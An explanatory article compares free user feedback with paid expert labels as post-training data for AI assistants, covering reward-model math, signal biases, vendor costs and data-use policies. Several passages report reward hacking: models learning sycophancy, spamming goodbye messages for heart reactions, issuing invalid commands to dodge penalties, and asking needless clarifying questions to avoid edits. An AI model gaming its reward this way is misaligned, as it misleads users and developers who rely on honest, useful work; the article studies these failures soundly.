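# Free user feedback and paid expert labels as training data for AI assistants: costs, coverage and bias

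## How judgments of answers become training data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini starts as a language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word. Its developer then turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Much of post-training relies on people rating an answer or comparing two answers to the same question. The developer adjusts the model so that it writes more answers of the kind people judged to be good.

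Developers hire people with relevant knowledge to assess answers according to written instructions, and each assessment is a paid expert label. They can also collect production feedback, which is any signal about an answer's quality that comes from people using the product, such as a thumbs-up, a request for a second attempt, a correction or a failure to return. These two sources of human judgment differ in price, the tasks they cover and the kind of answer they favor. Many developers add AI feedback, in which another model judges the answers, usually against written principles or a scoring guide.

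### The training loop

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what post-training changes by giving two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model without post-training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, stopped after giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

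The developer usually begins by training the model to imitate good answers to questions until it reliably replies instead of rambling. The developer then picks a prompt, such as a question users often ask, has the model write several answers, and has a person judge them. Nobody can judge every answer that a long training run produces, so the developer uses the collected judgments to train a second model, the reward model. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model outputs one number that predicts how people would judge that answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle can then start again with the updated assistant.

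In mathematics and some programming tasks, a program can check the answer, and developers increasingly train on the result without a human judge. Human judgments matter most where no such check exists, as with advice, explanations, tone and most writing. Even there, developers rarely rely on one reward, and the weight they give each one affects how the assistant behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer.

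Judgments also become less useful as the model changes. Each model has its own tendencies and makes its own mistakes, so a judgment is most useful when it concerns an answer that the model in training might have written. In the strict sense, on-policy data are judgments of answers from the exact version in training. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, uses the term more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. A hired workforce that delivers in weekly batches can hardly do better than that, but a live product can collect judgments of the version in training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours and trains it on reactions to the version then in use.

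### From a judgment to a number

A question in Lambert's book about how to sleep better can illustrate the arithmetic. One answer is a single sentence with three tips, and the other is a long plan with headings and numbered steps.

Suppose that a hired labeler sees both and picks the long one. The standard way to turn that choice into a number is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

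$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Say that a half-trained reward model scores the long answer 1.2 and the short one 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula puts the chance that the labeler picks the long answer at 73 percent. Training minimizes a penalty, the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

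Because the labeler chose the long answer, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the short one, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have adjusted the scores more, raising the short answer's and lowering the long one's.

Now suppose that a user received only the long answer and tapped thumbs-up. There is no rejected answer to subtract, so the reward model becomes a yes/no classifier. It produces a score $u$, and $\sigma(u)$ is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. With $s = 1$ for a thumbs-up and $s = 0$ for a thumbs-down, the loss is:

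$$L = -\left[\, s \log \sigma(u) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u)) \,\right]$$

A score of 0.4 means a predicted probability of 60 percent. The thumbs-up then costs 0.51, and a thumbs-down would have cost 0.91.

The formulas look alike, but the pairwise one has a large advantage. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt and have the same judge, so the effect of an easy question or a generous judge cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down still includes those effects. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in training Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between, for instance, romantic role-play and image generation that a classifier could predict reactions well from the type of conversation, without considering the quality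 of the answer.

In a pairwise comparison, the chosen answer is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Pairwise scores are also not comparable across prompts, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the formula's result. Nie and colleagues found that long conversations got systematically lower scores, regardless of their difficulty.

Developers also have to decide how to treat answers that get no reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message, labeling each message 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent of a million training examples. A 0 can mean that the user hated the answer, or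 that they liked it but didn't tap anything. Because hearts are overrepresented in the training data, the classifier's output is also better suited to ranking answers than to predicting how many hearts they will get.

Some developers set the reward by hand instead of training a reward model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate this with a model that suggests code while a programmer types. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, which is better than showing nothing only when $p$ is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

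### What users do, and what it can be mistaken for

Users give explicit signals on purpose, by leaving a thumbs rating, reacting with an emoji or choosing between two answers. Developers infer implicit signals from users' behavior. The last five rows of the table list implicit signals.

| Signal | What the user does | When it arrives | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Taps up or down on an answer | After reading, often at the end of a conversation | A check of accuracy, or a verdict on one answer when the user means the whole conversation |
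| Reactions | Adds a heart or another emoji | After reading, often as a goodbye | A sign of usefulness, when the user is expressing warmth |
| Side-by-side choice | Picks one of two answers on the screen | At once | A considered preference, when the user barely compared them |
| Regeneration | Asks for another answer to the same prompt | Right after reading or skimming | A complaint, when the user wants a second version to choose from |
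| Edit kept | Leaves the assistant's code or text in place | Within about an hour for short coding tasks, later for long ones | Proof that the edit works, when the user has not checked it |
| Follow-up complaint | Rephrases the request, corrects the answer or asks for what was missing | With the next message | A fault in the answer, when the user has added a new wish |
| Continuation | Sends another message | Within minutes | Satisfaction, when the answer failed and the user is trying again |
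| Retention | Is still active after a set time | After days or weeks | Good answers, when the reason is habit or the lack of an alternative |

Timing alone can distort a thumbs rating. Nie and colleagues observed that users often don't rate an early clarifying question but do rate the concrete answer that follows. A classifier trained on those ratings favored wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to tap thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes. This made the classifier more sycophantic, meaning that it favored telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

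Follow-up complaints carry more information, because the user often says what went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a simple example. A user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, the assistant replies with a full sentence, and the user objects that they asked for one word. Given that objection, the same model can often produce the right reply, and the difference between how it answers with and without the objection becomes the training signal, word by word. But many complaints concern one person's wishes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The first recipe was not faulty, and a model trained to treat it as faulty would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. When they had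 a model sort real complaints, it classed only 48 percent as applying to all users with the same question.

Praise in conversation can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. On inspection, they found that users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests.

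The same message can count as both continuation and complaint. Meta's chatbot team counted a conversation as continued if the user wrote again within ten minutes, so an angry correction would count as a success under that signal and a failure under one based on complaints. This overlap is not rare. In the 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labeled message by message, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback on the previous answer, and little of it was praise. Continuation is a more sensible measure for a chatbot meant as entertainment, and at Meta it did track the preferences of trained annotators. For an assistant that should settle a question in one reply, continuation could mean that the answer failed.

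Retention is the hardest signal to trace to a particular answer. Han and colleagues defined it as being active between days 8 and 14 after first use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of retention, while the same increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7 percent lower odds. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot that day, but these are still correlations. People who enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

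### The paid expert's task

Hired experts judge answers under quite different conditions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a set of over 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five people independently judged each pair of answers. They rated correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness against written definitions, marked which answer was better and by how much on a six-step scale, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. The guidelines also included a box to tick when an answer should have addressed a mistake or ambiguity in the question, a case where users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are missing.

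The expert has no personal stake in the answer, because somebody else asked the question and the expert will not act on the reply or feel flattered by it. This helps against sycophancy, and Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the writer of a prompt should judge the answers at all. But the expert must guess what the asker wanted. Han and colleagues argue for user signals for this reason, since annotators who follow a developer's guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users.

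Not everyone whom developers pay to label answers is an expert. Crowd workers take on short tasks with little screening, and Wang and colleagues attribute the low quality of some early datasets partly to the use of crowd workers and volunteers under limited quality control. Their own specialists needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, or fluency in the relevant language. These requirements also make such labels expensive. However, 46 percent of the team's comparisons were on general topics, for which annotators had to meet lower requirements. Annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the team had first discarded outlying judgments and the pairs on which people disagreed most.

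### Reward, test and fault report

A developer can use feedback to reward a model during training, to test a new version, or to find faults. A developer that stops using feedback as a training reward can still use it for testing and finding faults.

When feedback is used as a reward, its errors also shape the model directly. Han and colleagues combined their heart classifier with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied the classifier's weight. At the highest weight, users gave 28 percent more hearts, but the helpfulness and safety scores fell. When pushed too far, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not want. It also happens with behavioral signals. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to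 issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded attempts did not lower its reward.

The usual test is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Such a test can expose a faulty reward. The reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version of Meta's character model above its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent in a week-long A/B test. Developers can also use a reward model for some of the testing before release. Across ten versions of Meta AI, the average heart score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the correlation may not hold for a model that has. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also cannot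 reveal a bias in those ratings. OpenAI's tests looked favorable for an update that the company withdrew days later as sycophantic.

Finding faults takes far less data, since one well-described complaint may be enough. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases when it saw the complaint and 70 percent when it didn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. Another model graded the revisions, and its grades agreed only weakly with human checks on these real conversations, so the finding that complaints help is more reliable than the size of the improvement.

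Complaints can also uncover faults outside the model's training. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude users began reporting worse answers in August 2025, and their persistent reports led to an investigation that found three infrastructure bugs. Users reported problems again in the spring of 2026, and one cause was a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic began looking into these reports in early March, but at first they were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

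## What paid expert labels cost

A developer that wants judgments on subjects it chooses usually has to buy them. Most developers use a data vendor, which recruits people, organizes their work and sells the results. The most complete published figures are for Mercor, a San Francisco vendor that hires professionals by the hour and bills AI developers for their work.

### Hourly pay and the vendor's share

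Wages for expert labelers vary widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, gives an average of $31 an hour for all AI trainers in early 2026, but licensed professionals can earn several times as much. The table combines the guide's estimates with rates on Mercor's website and the listings that Fortune (2026) found there.

| Worker | Hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists who rank chatbot answers | $12–25 | Mercor's pay guide |
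| Translators, editors, junior programmers | $25–53 | Mercor's pay guide |
| Biologists and social scientists with doctorates | $60–70 | Mercor's listings |
| Finance experts | $70–80, sometimes up to $150 | Mercor's listings, Fortune |
| Doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals | $75–200 or more | Mercor's pay guide |

Mercor wants to attract applicants, so it has a reason to advertise its highest pay rates. Rates like the one in the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) are exceptional. At Labelbox, another vendor, about 20 percent of contractors earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10 percent earn over $120, according to ForkLog.

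Pay has risen because the work has become harder. OpenAI drew wide criticism after it released ChatGPT in 2022 because Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour for labeling that helped make the chatbot less toxic. In *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024), the startup founder Matt Shumer said that middle-school-level data had once been good enough, but his field had since moved through high school and college level to expert level.

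The buyer pays more than the worker receives. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's article on financial documents, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects it to reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030.

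For its share, the vendor finds and screens people, pays them in dozens of countries and runs the software they work in. Developers can do some of this themselves, and OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former bankers directly. But an executive at the vendor Invisible told Fast Company Middle East that a client may want 50 computational biologists overnight and usable data within a week. Although he was defending his own business, few developers would want to keep that many specialists on staff for such a short job.

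### What the leading laboratories spend

In May 2026 Mercor was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week, according to two of its engineers, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*. That is roughly $470 per person per week, or about five hours' work at $90 an hour, so for most of them this is probably a side job. Mercor's co-founder Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, advertises a network of over five million experts, which is far larger than the active workforce.

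Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind assistants. The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) above $2 billion in June, and the research firm Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. Because Mercor is growing so fast, these figures are well above what customers have actually paid over a year. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information.

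Estimates for the whole market are rougher. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge (*Feeding the machine*) that AI laboratories would spend over $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it from about five companies. This estimate may be too high. Scale AI reportedly expected $2 billion in revenue that year, Surge AI had taken in over $1 billion the year before, and Mercor's 2025 total works out at about $360 million. Dozens of smaller vendors and the laboratories' own staff would have to account for the rest.

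OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and on simulated software in which models practice tasks, and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog. The planned 2025 spending was about 5 percent of the company's research and development spending that year, which The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts at roughly $19 billion. The six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

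These totals all combine judgments of answers with the other things vendors sell, such as example answers, grading guides and practice software. They show what developers will pay for human expertise, but give only an upper limit on what developers pay for labels.

### A purchase from contract to last batch

Lambert, who has bought this kind of data himself, describes the process in the chapter on preference data. The developer first needs a vendor, but good workers are scarce, so vendors favor customers with large budgets or well-known names, and a newcomer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win further orders. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that contract terms often forbid the customer from publishing the data.

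Vendors can also suddenly become unusable. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, rival laboratories left because they doubted that Scale would stay neutral, and demand at Handshake tripled. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, as 茄子 notes.

The developer and vendor then agree on the labeling instructions, a long document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. Outsiders rarely see one. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and later deleted them. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* provides a copy that he recovered. The developer also has to book people, giving mathematicians and programmers several weeks' notice. Vendors plan their workforces so tightly that the developer can't simply postpone.

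A small contract of about $500,000 typically runs for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The developer uses the early deliveries to find where the instructions were unclear or the labelers misread them, then adjusts the task and discards much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week, the new labels should be visibly improving the model.

Paid labels don't always improve a model. When Lambert's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, first bought human preferences, it was not ready to use them to improve test results. In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls that in the last weeks of collection the team had to keep gathering judgments on answers from models it had little confidence in. He estimates that developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never influenced a final model, and he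 treats this as a normal cost of the business.

Delay increases the waste because the model keeps changing while labelers fill the order. Suppose that in the first week the model pads its answers with background, and labelers keep choosing the shorter of two answers. Training on those choices removes the padding. By the fifth week, the model's main fault is leaving out important warnings. The early judgments don't cover missing warnings, and a reward model trained on them may even favor the faulty answers because they are short.

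At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, a six-week contract would span about 200 versions. Most developers update far less often, and Lambert concedes that nobody has documented the need for on-policy data well. Still, Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages, which suggests that fresh labels work better than old ones. Example answers written by people don't go out of date in this way, because developers use them before the model has developed its own patterns of response.

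### The price of one comparison

Hourly rates don't tell a developer how many judgments its money will buy. For that it needs the cost of a usable comparison, and a rough calculation is possible with five assumptions:

- The expert earns $90 an hour, near the middle of the $50–140 range in Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, a job listing.
- 65 percent of the bill reaches the expert, close to Mercor's reported two-thirds.
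- One comparison takes 15 minutes, enough to read two long answers, check some facts and write down a reason.
- Two experts judge each pair.
- The developer discards 20 percent of the pairs.

With $w$ for the hourly wage, $t$ for the time in hours, $n$ for the number of raters, $s$ for the worker's share of the bill and $d$ for the discarded share, the cost is:

$$C = \frac{w \cdot t \cdot n}{s\,(1-d)} = \frac{90 \times 0.25 \times 2}{0.65 \times 0.8} \approx 87$$

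An hour of the expert's time costs the developer $138, so a comparison that takes two raters a quarter of an hour each costs $69. One comparison in five is unusable, which raises the cost of each usable one to about $87. At that price, $500,000 buys fewer than 6,000 usable comparisons, even before the developer pays its own staff to write instructions and inspect the results. By contrast, Meta trained its classifier for heart reactions on a million messages from users.

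The result varies widely with the rater and the task. In the table, the worker's share is fixed at 65 percent and the discarded share at 20 percent.

| Rater and task | Cost per usable comparison | Comparisons for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts at $90 an hour, 15 minutes | $87 | 5,800 |
| Two experts at $90 an hour, 5 minutes | $29 | 17,300 |
| Two generalists at $20 an hour, 15 minutes | $19 | 26,000 |
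| Two generalists at $20 an hour, 5 minutes | $6 | 78,000 |
| Three specialists at $150 an hour, 30 minutes | $433 | 1,200 |

A label's cost is the labeler's pay rate multiplied by the time spent, so a quick judgment from a generalist costs less than a thirteenth as much as a careful one from an expert. The quick judgment may be good value for a question about tone, but a generalist's five minutes may be worth nothing for a question about drug doses.

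A dataset the size of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 (40,000 comparisons) would cost about $5.2 million on the first row's assumptions, but with three raters per pair. HelpSteer3 itself probably cost less, since nearly half of its comparisons were on general topics. If Mercor reaches its forecast margin of 56 percent, leaving workers 44 percent of the price, the $87 comparison would cost $128 even with no rise in wages.

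Vendors now also sell grading rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer to a particular question must meet. People who write them told The Verge that one rubric can easily take ten hours or more. At $138 an hour, ten hours of work costs nearly $1,400, and laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. An advantage of rubrics over comparisons is that developers can apply them to answers from any later version of the model.

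Even these sums are small for the richest developers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is $500,000 about every seven minutes. The time a purchase takes and the supply of suitable people are likely to limit such a developer before the price does. For a small company or a university, price is the first limit, and Lambert says that many new teams skip human data for reasons like these.

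### What users cannot supply

Those 15 minutes are valuable mainly because they give the expert time to check the answer. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, and a programmer can run the code. A user who asked because they didn't know the answer would probably struggle to do either. The need for expert checking depends on the subject. William Falcon, who runs the AI development platform Lightning AI, told Goldman that legal advice is high stakes and needs expert labels, whereas a chat with a virtual best friend does not.

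Payment also lets the developer choose the questions. Vendors have advertised for nuclear engineers and animal trainers, and one received a request for woodworking expertise. If an assistant is bad at woodworking, few woodworkers will use it, so the developer will get little feedback to improve it. On dangerous subjects there may be plenty of users, but their feedback is a poor guide because people tend to praise a model for complying with improper requests, as Liu and colleagues found. A hired chemist can judge whether a refusal was necessary or whether an answer revealed too much.

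Written instructions also make the standard explicit. A developer can decide that accuracy matters more than friendliness and require every rater to apply that rule. If the developer later changes the rule, it can have the same answers rated again under the new one, which would be impractical with users' thumbs ratings.

Paid raters can also give reasons for their choices, as NVIDIA's did for HelpSteer3. But developers often make little use of this detail, and one that trains only on which answer the rater preferred gets a single binary label for its $87. Anthropic's early labelers marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic trained its reward model only on which answer won. Developers can also train on written critiques, though Lambert notes that they don't often do so extensively.

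### Errors that a second rater does not catch

Hiring two raters per pair guards against carelessness. Suppose each rater picks the better answer 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68 percent of pairs and be right on 94 percent of those. The developer can keep only the pairs they agree on, which raises the cost of the comparison in the example from $87 to $102.

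However, discarding disagreements may also discard useful information. Two doctors may disagree about how much to tell a frightened patient even though both read the answers carefully and followed the instructions. Lambert lists it as an open question whether such disagreement is noise or information. He also asks whether raters follow the instructions or fall back on their own values. The high agreement in HelpSteer3 doesn't settle either question, because that figure excludes the most disputed pairs.

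The calculation also fails when raters share a bias. If both prefer long answers, they will agree on the longer one even when it is worse, and their agreement will make the wrong label look reliable. Lambert says raters give too much weight to an answer's opening and reward length, familiar formatting and flattery, but he doesn't say how often each bias decides a comparison. Developers can detect and correct for length and formatting fairly easily, but flattery is harder because instructions seldom cover it.

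Paid raters are less susceptible to flattery when they judge answers to somebody else's question, but many judge answers to their own. In Anthropic's early setup, the labeler held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies at each step. The labeler was therefore also the user, and had much the same reasons as any user to enjoy being told they were right. Separating the two roles is difficult in long conversations because someone has to write each new message before the model can reply.

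According to *Feeding the machine*, models trained on preferences tend to learn simple tricks, such as telling users they have made an excellent point, rather than habits like checking facts against reliable sources. This still happens when specialists judge the answers, which often just sound more expert. A legal answer can have the right structure and vocabulary but cite a case that doesn't exist, and a rater who doesn't look the case up will reward it.

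Some errors come from the vendors. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI as an alternative after earlier jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where he received data badly labeled by poorly paid people without relevant backgrounds. A newer risk is that a language model produced part of the data, which Interconnects warns vendors can hardly rule out. If raters secretly ask a chatbot, the developer pays expert prices for AI feedback it could have generated itself for far less.

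## What production feedback costs and how much of it there is

Users don't charge for rating an answer, and storing a rating costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so each additional rating is practically free. But before ratings can improve a model, the developer has to get users' permission and build a system that records the ratings, cleans them, retrains the model and checks the result. Most of these costs change little whether the system handles a thousand ratings a day or a million. With paid labels, each additional label costs about as much as the first.

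### Building and running the system

To train Composer on production feedback, Cursor uses software in its code editor that turns programmers' actions into signals, data pipelines that carry the signals to the training system, and a fast release process that delivers the new version to users. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, because the signal is so noisy that only large batches produce progress, according to Jackson and colleagues. The gains were useful but small for such a complex system. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that programmers kept rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

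Engineers also have to monitor how the reward affects the model's behavior. At one point Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because the reward never penalized it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

A side-by-side choice costs more than a thumbs rating because the model has to write two answers. If the second answer costs half a cent to generate and one user in ten chooses between them, each choice costs five cents. That is trivial compared with an expert's judgment, which costs about $35 if it takes a quarter of an hour at the $138 an hour calculated earlier. But an agent may work on a task for an hour. If a second attempt costs $5 in computing, each choice costs $50 at the same response rate, and the user has to compare two long pieces of work.

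The developer then has to clean the data. Han and colleagues noticed that their classifier for heart reactions penalized justified refusals, since users rarely give a refusal a heart. They tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias. Expert annotators had supplied the judgments behind both the safety reward and the helpfulness reward, so Meta still needed paid labels to correct the free feedback.

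Conversations also contain names, addresses and medical details. OpenAI has an internal language model called Privacy Filter that strips personal information from messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in research on the product. For training data, OpenAI promises only to reduce the amount of personal information. Google's human reviewers, some of them from outside contractors, read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google therefore still pays for these labels, although users supply the questions.

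Developers also have to pay for the computing used in retraining. One round of Meta's training with hearts took 256 H100 chips one to two days, or roughly 6,100 to 12,300 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is $18,000 to $37,000, about the price of 500 to 1,000 expert judgments. Training on paid labels requires computing too, so user feedback adds to this cost mainly when the developer retrains more often to keep up with fresh data.

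### The cost to users

Users bear some of the burden of production feedback. To get their judgments of a new version's answers, a developer has to release it before knowing whether they will like it. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a version of Cursor's code suggestions and collecting enough reactions for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Their training method also needs some randomness in what the model suggests, so programmers sometimes see a suggestion it would not have ranked first.

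Such a test can involve many people. In Meta's A/B test with hearts, a baseline model and two models trained for hearts each answered at least a million prompts. The model trained most strongly for hearts scored 16 percent lower on helpfulness than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, or about 21,000 extra messages per million, and some of these went to people who did not want to end the conversation.

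The test had to be large because a million prompts to the baseline model produced only about 1,000 hearts. The more moderately trained model got 9.7 percent more, or about 97 extra hearts per million prompts, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.034). With 100,000 prompts per model, even the other model's 28 percent gain would have narrowly missed significance. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the smaller gain is less certain than it looks.

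### Permission to train on conversations

A developer also needs the right to use what people type. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all train on consumers' conversations, but their terms differ.

On ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, training is on by default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains how to turn it off with a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". In some cases, such as sessions under a program for sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI may use the content even if the setting is off.

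Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had switched this on. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed this for the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide whether their chats could train future models, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. Wheeler's description is more useful for estimating supply, because many people never change a setting. Anthropic also now keeps the chats of users who agree for five years instead of 30 days, so it can have old conversations judged again under new instructions.

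Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, whether chats are used for training depends on a setting called Keep activity. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Google's legal basis for training on chats is its "legitimate interests", which does not require consent, though users may have a right to object.

Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data and continuously adds new ones. Sources conflict on whether users can refuse. Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training* (2025) tells users that they cannot object to training on their chats with Meta's bots, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact also reported in November 2025 that users cannot refuse. An undated copy of Meta's objection form includes interactions with its AI features in the right to object. Meta may have changed its policy, or the form may apply only in some countries.

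| Company | Consumer chats used for training | How long the company keeps them | Effect of a rating after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | In the user's history until deleted; temporary chats up to 30 days | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Anthropic | Unless the user opts out | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
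| Google | While Keep activity is on | 18 months by default, up to three years if a reviewer has read them, 72 hours with the setting off | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads |
| Meta | Yes | Case by case for data from the Meta AI app | Unclear, because sources disagree on whether users can opt out |

When users opt out of training, developers lose mainly implicit signals, such as rephrased requests and abandoned conversations, and few explicit ones, such as thumbs ratings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out rates a response, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company unlinks feedback from the user's identity before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other chats.

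Business customers are a bigger gap. OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare plans or from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, unless the customer opts in. It also lets API customers turn on a thumbs-down button that offers to share the conversation. Anthropic's change of August 2025 likewise left out its API and its products for companies, governments and schools. Google warns that different terms may apply to work and school accounts. When a business uses Meta's AI to answer customers, however, Meta may use those customers' messages and feedback to improve its AI.

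### How many ratings a large assistant can collect

Chatterji and colleagues report that people on consumer plans sent ChatGPT an average of 2,627 million messages a day in the week to June 26, 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. If users rated one answer in a thousand, the share of Meta AI's messages that get a heart, ChatGPT would have collected about 2.6 million ratings a day.

The same number of expert judgments at $35 each would cost about $91 million a day. Three months of that would exceed the $8 billion OpenAI planned to spend on experts and practice software in all of 2030. Generalists who earn $20 an hour cost the developer about $31 an hour including the vendor's share, or $2.56 for a five-minute judgment. At that price, the same number of judgments would still cost nearly $7 million a day.

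The supply is probably larger now. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users across all its products, CTV News reported. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users each sent about 26 messages a week. A billion people writing at that rate would produce about 3.7 million ratings a day. They may write more, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

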